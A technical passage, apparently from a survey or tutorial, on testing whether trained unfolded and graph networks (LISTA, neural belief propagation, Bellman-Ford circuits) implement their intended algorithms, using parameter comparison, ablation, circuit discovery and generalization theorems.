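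The target of training also changes which parameters are correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, studied LISTA networks whose outputs converge to the true signal instead of the Lasso solution. They assumed noiseless measurements, sparse signals of limited size and bounded matrices, and proved that with increasing depth

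$$W_z - (I - W_x D) \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{threshold} \to 0$$

The thresholds must go to zero because a deep layer has to preserve both a signal and its double. Doubling the signal doubles the linear part of the layer, but soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from each nonzero weight in both cases. The layer can preserve both signals only if that amount is zero. In a 16-layer network trained without noise, both quantities approached zero with depth.

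The matrix condition holds for ISTA, but also for many matrices $W_x$ that are not multiples of $D^\top$. ISTA's thresholds stay at $\lambda/L$, whereas a network that recovers the signal must have falling thresholds. A tester who compared this network with ISTA would therefore wrongly report its thresholds as a fault. Chen and colleagues interpret the falling thresholds as a sequence of Lasso problems with decreasing $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ gives fast progress towards an inaccurate answer, which the smaller values then correct.

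### Weights that a formula can replace

Good weights that can be computed without training provide a new textbook value to compare with the learned weights. *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) computes such weights for networks that recover the true signal. It chooses the matrix $W$ that minimizes the sum of squared entries of $W^\top D$, subject to $W_j^\top D_j = 1$ for every pattern $j$. Column $j$ of $W$ then responds fully to pattern $j$ and as little as possible to the others.

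Suppose a dictionary $D$ has the two patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the signal contains them with weights 1 and 0.5, so $x = (1.3, 0.4)$. ISTA's matrix gives $D^\top x = (1.3, 1.1)$, because the patterns overlap and each entry includes a contribution from the other pattern. The ALISTA matrix $W$ has columns $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, so $W^\top x$ is exactly $(1, 0.5)$. One layer with this matrix, a step size of 1 and no threshold recovers the weights.

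A dictionary with more patterns than pixels doesn't allow such complete cancellation, so the thresholds have to remove what is left. Liu and colleagues prove fast convergence for parameters in which each threshold is proportional to the largest error the previous layers could have left. Training then sets only a step size and a threshold per layer. For a 16-layer network with 500 patterns and 250 measurements, that reduces the trained values from about six million to 32. The accuracy was comparable to LISTA's, which suggests most of LISTA's trained values were unnecessary for this task.

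But the formula explains good weights for recovering signals, not for solving the Lasso. Ablin and colleagues point out that a network with ALISTA's matrix can't learn to minimize the Lasso objective, because the matrix isn't aligned with $D$. In their experiments, the network didn't converge.

The 2021 paper on tuning LISTA also replaced the step sizes and thresholds. Its network, HyperLISTA, adds momentum and computes each layer's threshold from how badly the current estimate fits the measurements. Only three numbers remain to be tuned. HyperLISTA nearly matched the best LISTA variants on familiar data and did better on signals with unfamiliar sparsity or magnitudes. This supports the view that useful thresholds mainly track the remaining error.

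### Step sizes that make sense only together

Ablin and colleagues' lemma does not fix the step size, so the tester has to judge it separately. The textbook value $1/L$ is safe for any state, but it is often smaller than necessary. If only the patterns in a set $S$ have nonzero weights, the relevant constant is $L_S$, the largest eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$, where $D_S$ contains only the columns for those patterns. A step smaller than $2/L_S$ lowers the Lasso objective as long as it gives no new pattern a nonzero weight.

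The difference can be large. For large random Gaussian dictionaries, Ablin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{L_S}{L} \to \left(\frac{1 + \sqrt{\zeta\gamma}}{1 + \sqrt{\gamma}}\right)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of patterns per pixel and $\zeta$ is the fraction of patterns in use, chosen at random. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.36, so the safe step is almost three times the textbook one. They trained a 20-layer network that learned only step sizes, and most of its steps lay between $1/L_S$ and $2/L_S$. A tester who knew only the textbook limit would have misjudged them.

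Even a step that is too large on its own can be correct as part of a sequence. Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, studied gradient descent on a quadratic objective with a trained step size $\gamma_t$ in each layer. The learned steps zigzagged between large and small values, which no standard rule for a single step explains. Along a direction where the objective has curvature $\lambda$ (here an eigenvalue, not the Lasso penalty), $T$ steps multiply the error by

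$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} (1 - \gamma_t \lambda)$$

The best step sizes for the worst possible curvature between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ come from the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial:

$$\gamma_t = \left[\frac{\lambda_{\max} + \lambda_{\min}}{2} + \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2t+1}{2T}\pi\right)\right]^{-1}$$

With curvatures from 1 to 9 and two steps, the formula gives step sizes of 0.128 and 0.460. The larger step alone would more than triple the error along the steepest direction. But the smaller step reduces that error to 15% of its previous size, so together they leave 47%. No other direction keeps a larger share of its error, whereas two steps at the best constant size, 0.2, can leave 64%.

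Takabe and Wadayama sorted the learned steps by size and found them close to the Chebyshev values in five training runs, especially for the smaller steps. Sorting is valid because reordering the factors in the product doesn't change the final output. The learned order depended on the starting values. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different parameters in every layer, although their intermediate states differ.

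The learned steps were close to the Chebyshev steps, a known method, but didn't match them exactly. With six layers, the largest remaining fraction of the error was 0.074 for the learned steps, 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps and 0.262 for the best constant step. The gap between the learned and Chebyshev steps arose because training minimized the average error over all directions, while the Chebyshev steps minimize the worst case.

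A network can have correct parameters in every layer and still not reach the algorithm's answer. Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, trained only the step sizes of a 120-layer ISTA network, so every layer with a positive step size satisfied $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W = D$ exactly. When they trained it on the Lasso objective, it reached nearly the same answer as ISTA in fewer steps, and its early step sizes zigzagged too. When they trained it on the true signals, it recovered those signals more accurately but did not minimize the Lasso objective. Its steps were large for the first 20 layers and small afterwards, so it presumably stopped short of the Lasso solution, which is a biased estimate of the signal.

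### Matrices that resist interpretation

Without a theorem guiding the comparison, the appearance of a trained matrix is weak evidence of whether the network still implements its algorithm. In *Some Intriguing Observations on the Learnt Matrices in Deep Unfolded Networks*, Nareddy, Perumal and Seelamantula examined a 15-layer LISTA network that used the same two matrices in every layer. ISTA's matrix $W_z = I - \eta D^\top D$, with the textbook step size $\eta$, has large positive diagonal entries, but in the trained network those entries were negative. Some of the trained matrix's singular values, which measure how much it can stretch a vector, also exceeded 1, while ISTA's did not.

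ISTA with a larger step size can produce both of these differences. In the one-number problem, a step size of 1.5 gives $W_z = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and ISTA still converges. With a step size above $2/L$, ISTA's matrix also has a singular value above 1. It would be more informative to measure how far $W_z$ is from $I - W_x D$, and then how far $W_x$ is from a multiple of $D^\top$.

Nareddy and colleagues also repeated the trained layer up to 1,000 times. The size of the output stayed nearly constant with soft-thresholding but grew enormously without it. They suggest that soft-thresholding, with the relatively high thresholds learned in the first layers, keeps the network stable. Judging the layer by its matrix alone would therefore be misleading.

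Their most surprising finding was that the entries of both trained matrices followed a nearly Gaussian distribution, whether the original matrix's entries were Gaussian, uniform, exponential or two-valued. Training can therefore move the weights far from their textbook values. But we can't tell what the layer computes from this distribution, since shuffling a matrix's entries would leave the distribution the same and ruin the computation.

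Van Gorp and colleagues avoided the problem of equivalent parameters by comparing the functions instead. ISTA and LISTA are both piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions where the output is a linear function of the input. Two networks that compute the same function have the same regions, whatever their parameters. To count the regions, they moved along paths between training inputs and recorded how often the Jacobian changed, which marks a new region.

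Van Gorp and colleagues trained LISTA networks from the same starting values with two different losses. Training on absolute error gave fewer and larger regions than training on squared error. The learned values therefore depend on the loss as well as on the problem, even when both losses have the same true signal as their target.

### Slots with no textbook value

Reading the learned parameters works worst when a neural network computes the algorithm's parameters. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to compute the step sizes and thresholds separately for each input. The LSTM's weights have no counterpart in ISTA, so a reader has nothing to compare them with. HyperLISTA computes similar parameters with short formulas that a reader can inspect.

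A tester can still record the step sizes and thresholds that the LSTM produces and judge them as before. But this check covers only the inputs tried, so it loses the main advantage of reading parameters. Some neural slots correspond to a textbook function, such as multiplication by a constant in damped belief propagation. The tester can compare the outputs of such a slot with that function, but the individual weights remain uninformative.

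## Removing or replacing the learned parts

When a slot holds a neural network with no known correct weights to compare against, a tester can still remove or replace part of the network and see how the answers change. Researchers use this method, called ablation, to find out what depends on that part. Testers can use three kinds of ablation to answer different questions about a structured network.

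- Put the textbook value back in a learned slot. The change in performance measures what learning added there.
- Delete everything outside a proposed circuit, a small set of connections thought to do the work. If the answers stay correct, the circuit is sufficient.
- Delete the circuit and keep the rest. If the answers fail, the circuit is necessary.

A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary if the network contains a second copy of the same computation. A circuit that performs only part of the computation can be necessary without being sufficient.

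### Putting the textbook value back

Belief propagation is a standard way to decode error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Each parity check in such a code requires certain bits to sum to an even number. In *Pruning and Quantizing Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, Buchberger, Häger and colleagues (2020) unrolled six rounds of the algorithm and multiplied the messages by trained weights. Setting every weight to one gives the updates of ordinary belief propagation.

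For a 32-bit code, the decoder started with 620 parity checks in each decoding round, or 3,720 in total. The check with the smallest weight was repeatedly removed and the decoder retrained, until 1,170 checks remained. After all the weights were then set to one, the decoder needed 0.48 decibels (about 12%) more signal power for the same error rate. For a 128-bit code, it needed 0.47 decibels more.

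These figures measure only what the weights added, because the decoder kept its learned choice of parity checks. That choice also mattered, since a decoder with the same number of randomly chosen checks did clearly worse.

Resetting one learned part at a time to its textbook value can exaggerate that part's importance. Suppose one trained layer doubles all the numbers it receives and the next layer halves them. Replacing either layer's factor with the textbook value of 1 makes the answer wrong by a factor of two, but replacing both changes nothing. Retraining the remaining parts after a replacement, as with ALISTA's computed matrices, avoids this problem but produces a different network from the one under test.

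A drop in performance after deleting a part also doesn't show what that part was doing. *A Design Space Study for LISTA and Beyond* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that pruning LISTA's existing connections consistently made it worse, but adding connections absent from ISTA consistently made it better. The connections evidently contribute to performance, though not necessarily by carrying out ISTA's steps.

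### A ten-parameter circuit for Bellman-Ford

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuit inside a shortest-path network of the kind Nerem and colleagues studied. The network had two layers, matching two rounds of Bellman-Ford, and 18,240 connections between individual neurons. They trained it on a few graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty on parameter size, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes.

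Deleting the connections one by one would require a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the deletions at once, using a normal input and a corrupted copy. Here the copy kept the graph's nodes and edges, but every edge had length 0, and the starting distances were swapped: the source started at 1,000 and every other node at 0. The score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

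$$(z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the outputs of neuron $i$ on the normal and corrupted inputs, $\psi_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the network's two answers. A more accurate version averages the derivative over several steps between the two inputs.

A graph network runs the same neurons at every node, so each connection gets many scores. He and colleagues average these scores over the nodes, then over the graphs, and then take the absolute value. Positive and negative scores can therefore cancel, which could hide a connection that matters in opposite ways at different nodes.

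The method builds the circuit by taking the connections in order of score and adding, for each one, the highest-scoring complete path from input to output that contains it. The result is always a connected network that can run on its own.

The search found a circuit of 10 connections, the number that Nerem and colleagues' theorem predicts. The test loss was 0.0578 for the whole network and 0.0545 for the circuit alone, so the circuit is sufficient. Removing the circuit raised the loss to about 21,871, so the circuit is also necessary. The exact size of that last figure means little, because the loss sums relative errors $|1 - y/\hat y|$, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat y$ is the network's answer, and these grow without limit as $\hat y$ approaches zero.

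This network was an easy case, since ranking the connections by the size of their weights gave the same ten, presumably because the penalty had already pushed most of the others towards zero. Four further training runs produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

The network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the ten connections of the final circuit couldn't do so alone until about 3,000. At 1,000 passes the search found a sufficient circuit of 73 connections, and at 2,000 passes one of 31. He and colleagues conclude that the extra connections were a working part of the early circuit, not a separate store of memorized answers. A failed sufficiency test may therefore only mean that the proposed circuit is too small.

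In another version, the fixed minimum compared a node's neighbours but left out the node's own current distance, so the trained part had to learn that comparison. The circuit had 17 connections, few enough for He and colleagues to work out how it did this. If $a$ is the best distance offered by a neighbour and $b$ is the node's own, the circuit computes approximately

$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(a - b,\, 0)$$

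### Answering reachability from the distance

He and colleagues also trained a network jointly to find shortest distances and to decide which nodes the source can reach. The usual algorithm for reachability is breadth-first search, which ignores edge lengths. For this task, the network received a separate input that was 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. On the test graphs, which included extra trees to provide more unreachable nodes, it classified every node correctly.

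The circuit had 11 of the network's 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. Its reachability output was

$$\text{score} = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where $h$ is the network's internal value for the distance. A positive score means "reachable", so the network was checking whether $h$ was below about 9.04. Nodes that the source can't reach keep their large starting distance and fall on the other side of the threshold. The network had learned a shortcut instead of breadth-first search.

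He and colleagues couldn't have detected the shortcut from the test accuracy of 100%, because it gave the same answer as breadth-first search at every node tested. They didn't detect it from the deletion results either. The circuit alone reached 98.31% accuracy, and the network without it reached 81.98%. The second figure is exactly the accuracy of calling every node reachable, so it isn't evidence that the other connections could do much of the task. They found the shortcut by reading the few connections that remained.

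The formula can also be used to find inputs on which the shortcut should fail. Multiplying every edge length by a large number doesn't change which nodes are reachable, but it should push $h$ above the threshold and make the network classify reachable nodes as unreachable. Another test would move the reachability mark to a different node, without changing the distance inputs, to see whether the network follows the mark as breadth-first search would or ignores it as the shortcut would.

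He and colleagues also studied a network trained on seven graph algorithms, with 99,712 connections in its shared part. In circuits built from the 500 highest-scoring connections, less than 1% of that part, related algorithms shared many connections. But circuits with hundreds of connections are too large to reduce to a short formula, so a shortcut like the one for reachability would be harder to spot.

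### Modules that do not do their named job

Neural module networks translate a sentence into a program whose steps are small trained networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the program finds and counts the dogs, filters for the black ones and counts those, then compares the two counts. The program reads like an explanation of the answer, but training usually rewards only the final answer.

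Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules did the jobs they were named for. For 536 examples, annotators marked the objects that each module should have selected. The faithfulness score combines the share of a module's selections that were correct with the share of the correct objects that it selected. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only among boxes that another system had drawn.

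| Count module | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with access to the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum of the incoming probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small network that ignores the image but handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same small network, with two further changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

A "count" module that has access to the image can find and filter the objects itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, yet "count" correctly returned three. A plain sum in place of "count" can't find or filter objects, so training has to improve the earlier modules instead. The two further changes were to train "find" and "filter" directly on another dataset, and to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. If the rest of the sentence isn't hidden, the internal representation of "car" in "red car" may already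 include the colour, and "find" can then do the filtering meant for "filter".

Removing modules can also make the remaining ones less faithful. In a version of the network that answered questions about text, the researchers left out the modules for sorting and comparing. The "find" module then had to select the longest touchdown, although it was meant to list all of them.

Faithful modules didn't reliably help with new kinds of problem. The least faithful image network tended to generalize best, but in the text version, training each module on its own task raised the score on unfamiliar comparisons from 32.3 to 78.3. Good performance on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that the modules perform the operations they are named for.

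Later work examined how much the layout must separate a network's parts for them to specialize. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gave each half of a network a different handwritten digit, in a task where the halves needed to exchange only one bit. By two of their three measures, the halves began to specialize only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) adds that a module may consist of combinations of neurons, so deleting neurons one at a time could miss it.

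### Other parts can compensate

Suppose two channels in a shortest-path network carry the same distance and the next layer takes the smaller value. Removing either channel alone leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both breaks the computation.

In the language model GPT-2 small, three attention heads (units that move information between words) normally help complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

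Gong and colleagues prove that a backup part that is idle in the intact network can look exactly like an irrelevant one. They therefore remove the main part first, then measure how much more important each remaining part becomes. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for deleting heads one at a time from the intact model.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on to produce it. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate were already working against the removed signal. They describe a part's contribution to the answer as

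$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the part contributes −2 before the removal and +1 after it, so it appears to have come to the rescue. In four language models, 68 of the 81 parts they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

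The two accounts differ on whether a tester could find the compensating parts without removing anything. A counterweight already affects the intact model's answers, while a perfectly idle backup does not. On either account, a small drop in performance after one deletion can understate how much the network normally relies on the deleted part.

Deletion can also make a part look more important than it is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which three parts output the bits $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the network's output always equals $x_2$. Deleting any single part causes errors, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ does not. Tests should therefore delete groups of parts as well as single ones.

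### The replacement value matters

To delete a part, the tester has to replace its output with another value, such as zero, the part's average output or its output on a different input. The test's result can depend on which value the tester chooses. Suppose a node in a shortest-path network receives the distances 0.6 and 0.8 and takes the minimum. If the tester deletes the 0.8 by setting it to zero, the answer drops from 0.6 to 0, and a route that the network wasn't using looks essential. Replacing the 0.8 with a very large number leaves the answer at 0.6, as removing that route from Bellman-Ford would.

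Setting a neuron to zero can be misleading in other networks too. If a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one, the midpoint, 2, carries no information about which the model has read. Setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses its signal on the true statement and exaggerates it on the false one. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying the value gradually and plotting the effect instead.

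Hadad and colleagues measured this sensitivity in small image classifiers. They searched for circuits with the deleted parts set to zero, then checked whether each circuit still matched the network over a continuous range of replacement values. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. When they used averages instead of zeros, 33% to 63% did.

A replacement can also put the network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many kinds of intervention. The network may then give a wrong answer because its later layers can't handle the unfamiliar state, even if the replaced part was unimportant. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) discusses the same problem for deletion tests on graph networks.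 One response is to retrain the model on the altered data, but that again tests a different network.

An intervention can also put a network in an unfamiliar state that produces the expected answer in the wrong way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models and set their thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the prompts alone never activated them. Interventions could activate these pathways and produce the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones didn't reliably identify these cases. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance.

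Liu and Chen's test limits the later neurons to the range of values they have in natural runs and checks whether the answer stays the same. It worked well when single neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. The problem may be uncommon in practice, since at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes from one restricted type of search on a grammar task were suspicious.

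### Parts that are idle during the test

A deletion test can also miss a part's role, as it does with Liu and Chen's pathways. Removing them changes no answer on any test prompt, but they can determine the answer once the network enters a different state. Similarly, in a network that adds numbers, a part that acts only on long carries would seem unnecessary in a test on random sums.

Testing the inputs that are hard for the algorithm reduces this risk, but the match can still fail on inputs very close to the tested ones. Hadad and colleagues selected circuits that matched the network on sampled images, then checked them on all the images within a small distance of those samples. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits still matched, depending on the dataset. When they used a proof at each step of the search, all the circuits matched and were only slightly larger. But each search with proofs took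 3 to 50 minutes even on small networks, compared with less than a second for sampling.

If the tester deletes part of a network and the answers stay correct, the network doesn't need that part to get the tested inputs right, even if other parts compensated. But if the part stays in the network, it could still affect the answers on new inputs. Leaving it out permanently removes that uncertainty. For example, anyone who runs He and colleagues' ten-connection circuit instead of the full network doesn't have to consider what the other 18,230 connections would do on an unfamiliar graph.

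## Theorems that turn a small training loss into a guarantee

Testing a circuit on 300 graphs can't show that it is correct on every graph, even when the circuit has only ten connections and needs all of them. Nerem and colleagues proved that if their shortest-path network's loss on a few small graphs is close enough to the minimum, the network must carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size.

### Why ordinary bounds stop at familiar inputs

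Learning theory has long had theorems that connect training error to error on new inputs. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the classic one for yes-or-no questions. Let $d$ be the VC-dimension, which measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is. Suppose the number of random training examples is at least

$$\frac{C\,d}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

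for a certain constant $C$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the family that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new inputs.

Those new inputs must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It may have learned the right rule, or a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the theorem doesn't rule out either one. Similarly, if the training graphs have at most six nodes, the theorem doesn't rule out a network that finds shortest paths in graphs of that size and does something else in larger ones.

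Aaronson and colleagues prove a stronger result for sparse rules, which depend on only a few features of the input. Such a rule still works when the other features change arbitrarily, as long as the relevant ones keep the same distribution. The relevant features include any that the learned rule uses, even if the correct rule ignores them, which is why the pixel is a problem. A preference for sparse rules helps because the faulty rule needs the pixel as an extra feature.

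Larger graphs can contain longer distances than any in training, which also changes the relevant features. Nerem and colleagues' theorem still covers these graphs because it shows what the trained parameters must be.

### Five parameters and eight graphs

Their simplest network performs one step with five parameters. Write $d_u$ for the current distance at node $u$, $w_{(u,v)}$ for an edge length, and $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$. The new value at $v$ is

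$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(W_{11}\, d_u + W_{12}\, w_{(u,v)} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

This is a Bellman-Ford step if

$$w_2 W_{11} = 1, \qquad w_2 W_{12} = 1, \qquad w_2 b_1 + b_2 = 0$$

with $w_2$ positive and $b_1$ not negative. For example, take $W_{11} = W_{12} = 2$, $b_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $b_2 = -1.5$. If the neighbours offer total distances of 4 and 6, the inner values are 11 and 15. The minimum is 11, and the output is $5.5 - 1.5 = 4$.

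The training set has eight graphs. Four of them are single edges with lengths $a$ of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at the usual large starting distance, here called $\beta$. The correct output at the other node is $a$, and the network computes

$$\sigma\big(w_2 \min\{\sigma(W_{11}\beta + b_1),\; \sigma(W_{12}\,a + b_1)\} + b_2\big)$$

There are two ways for this output not to depend on $a$. The minimum may select the first term, or the second term may be zero because $W_{12}a + b_1$ is negative. In either case the output is a constant, which can be right for only one value of $a$. So at most two of the four graphs can escape in these ways, and on the remaining two the output is

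$$w_2 W_{12}\, a + (w_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

This is a straight line in $a$ that must equal $a$ at two different points, so its slope must be 1 and its intercept 0, which gives two of the three conditions.

The other four graphs have two edges, of lengths $a$ and 0, with $a$ now 10, 12, 14 or 16. The first Bellman-Ford step has already run, so the middle node holds the distance $a$. The network has to pass this distance to the last node, and the same argument gives $w_2 W_{11} = 1$. The training graphs also determine the signs. For instance, a negative $b_1$ would give the source a positive distance instead of 0.

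If every output on the eight training graphs is within $\epsilon/20$ of the correct value, with $\epsilon < 1$, then on any graph the output for a correct value $d$ lies between $(1-\epsilon)d - \epsilon$ and $(1+\epsilon)d + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a training error of at most 0.005 guarantees an output between 44.9 and 55.1 for a distance of 50. When Nerem and colleagues trained this network by gradient descent, the three combinations of parameters converged to 1, 1 and 0.

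### The theorem for larger networks

With thousands of parameters, a network could fit the small graphs in many ways, so the main theorem adds a charge for each parameter in use. It concerns a network with $L$ layers trained to perform $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford, where $L \ge K$. The subnetworks $f^{\mathrm{agg}}$ and $f^{\mathrm{up}}$ in each layer have $m$ layers of their own. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{v} \big|h_v - d_v^{(K)}\big| + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

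where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in all the training graphs together, and $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of parameters that are not zero (the "L0" penalty). The theorem requires

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, then on every allowed graph

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\,d_v^{(K)} \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1 + M\epsilon)\,d_v^{(K)}$$

The factor $M$ appears because the loss averages the error over $M$ nodes, and the entire error could fall on one node. The detailed proof compares pairs of training graphs, each of which may be off by $M\epsilon$, and ends with $2M\epsilon$ rather than $M\epsilon$. The abstract of the published version states only that the error is proportional to $\epsilon$, which is consistent with either figure.

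The smallest number of nonzero parameters that can do the task is $mL + mK + K$. With two layers, two steps and two-layer subnetworks, this is $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$, the size of the circuit that He and colleagues found. Two of the training graphs show why no smaller number is enough.

One graph is a single edge of length 1. If $f^{\mathrm{up}}$ gives a constant output in any layer, the two nodes become indistinguishable and get the same answer, although the correct answers are 0 and 1. Each of the $m$ layers of $f^{\mathrm{up}}$ therefore needs at least one nonzero weight in each of the network's $L$ layers, for a total of at least $mL$ nonzero weights.

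The other is a ladder with two rows of nodes, $v_0, \dots, v_K$ and $u_0, \dots, u_K$. Edges along a row have length 0, and edges that cross to the next position in the other row have length 1. The source is $v_0$, so the correct distances at the far end are 0 for $v_K$ and 1 for $u_K$. A layer can't separate two nodes at the same position if it ignores edge lengths, because their neighbours hold the same values, or if it ignores the neighbours' distances, because both nodes have edges of length 0 and 1. Only a layer that uses both can carry the difference one position further, so the network needs $K$ such layers. In each of them, $f^{\mathrm{agg}}$ needs one weight for each of its own $m$ layers and one more for its second input, which adds $mK + K$ weights in total.

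The limits on $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ ensure that a network satisfying the theorem has exactly the minimum number of nonzero parameters. Giving the same answer to two nodes whose distances differ by 1 adds at least $1/M$ to the loss, while the penalty for all the necessary parameters is less than $1/(2M)$, so dropping a necessary parameter always raises the total loss. One unnecessary parameter adds $\eta$, which is more than the allowed $\epsilon$, to the penalty. For the ten-parameter case, $M\epsilon$ is below 0.05.

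Once the spare parameters are gone, the whole network reduces to $K$ steps with two numbers each:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)}\big\{h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{(u,v)}\big\}$$

The rest of the training set measures these numbers. It consists mainly of paths with $K+1$ edges, where the first edge takes the values 0 to $2K$, one other edge is either 0 or $2K+1$, and the remaining edges are 0. As with the four single edges, only a limited number of these paths can fail to test the parameters. For two steps, a small error on the paths that do test them forces $\mu_1\mu_2$, $\mu_1\mu_2\nu_1$ and $\mu_2\nu_2$ to be close to 1. The first step may still double every distance if the second step halves it, so the network performs Bellman-Ford's steps up to a rescaling of the distances.

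The proof depends on three features of this case. The architecture already includes the minimum operation, so training only has to find the additions around it. Some setting of the parameters runs Bellman-Ford exactly, so the lowest possible loss is known to be $\eta(mL + mK + K)$. At that loss, the algorithm uses every nonzero parameter, so none are left for a second computation that could determine the output on unfamiliar graphs.

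### What the trained networks did

The number of nonzero parameters has no useful gradient for training, so Nerem and colleagues used an L1 penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values. Their main network, with two layers and 64 hidden units in each subnetwork, learned two steps of Bellman-Ford. They tested it on 200 graphs, including cycles, random graphs and complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. The test error, which adds up relative errors over the nodes of a graph, was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

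A one-layer network shows most clearly why low training error isn't enough. It reached a training error of 0.002 both with and without the penalty, but its test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

They also ran the two-step network three times in a row, to compute six steps. The table gives its errors on sparse random graphs.

| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
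|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

In a single run, even the network without the penalty did about as well on 1,000 nodes as on 100, so the layout alone may explain much of the ability to handle larger graphs. The penalty mattered more when errors could build up over repeated runs. Its benefit also varied with the design. In a narrower two-layer network, the error for two steps on 1,000 nodes was 0.0180 with the penalty and 0.0308 without.

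Language models, which lack this layout, have had more trouble with long problems. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) found that models trained on shortest paths did well on unseen maps but consistently failed on longer problems.

### Applying the guarantee to a real network

The theorem applies regardless of how training found the parameters, so a tester can compute the L0 loss of a finished network and check whether it is in the required range. Nerem and colleagues report that their L1-trained networks reached that range. But L0 counts a weight of 0.000001 the same as a weight of 1, and training with L1 often leaves tiny nonzero weights. The tester should set these to exactly zero, measure the loss again, and use the modified network, since that is the one the guarantee covers.

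An L1 penalty can also distort the weights it keeps by shrinking them, just as the Lasso shrinks the weights of useful patterns. The network with the lowest L1 loss may therefore not be an exact copy of Bellman-Ford, so a low L1 loss doesn't replace checking the L0 condition.

The tester must also know the true minimum of the loss. Here a formula gives it, but for a task without a known exact solution, a loss that has stopped falling may still be far above the minimum. Adding training graphs beyond the required set also weakens the bound, because it raises $M$.

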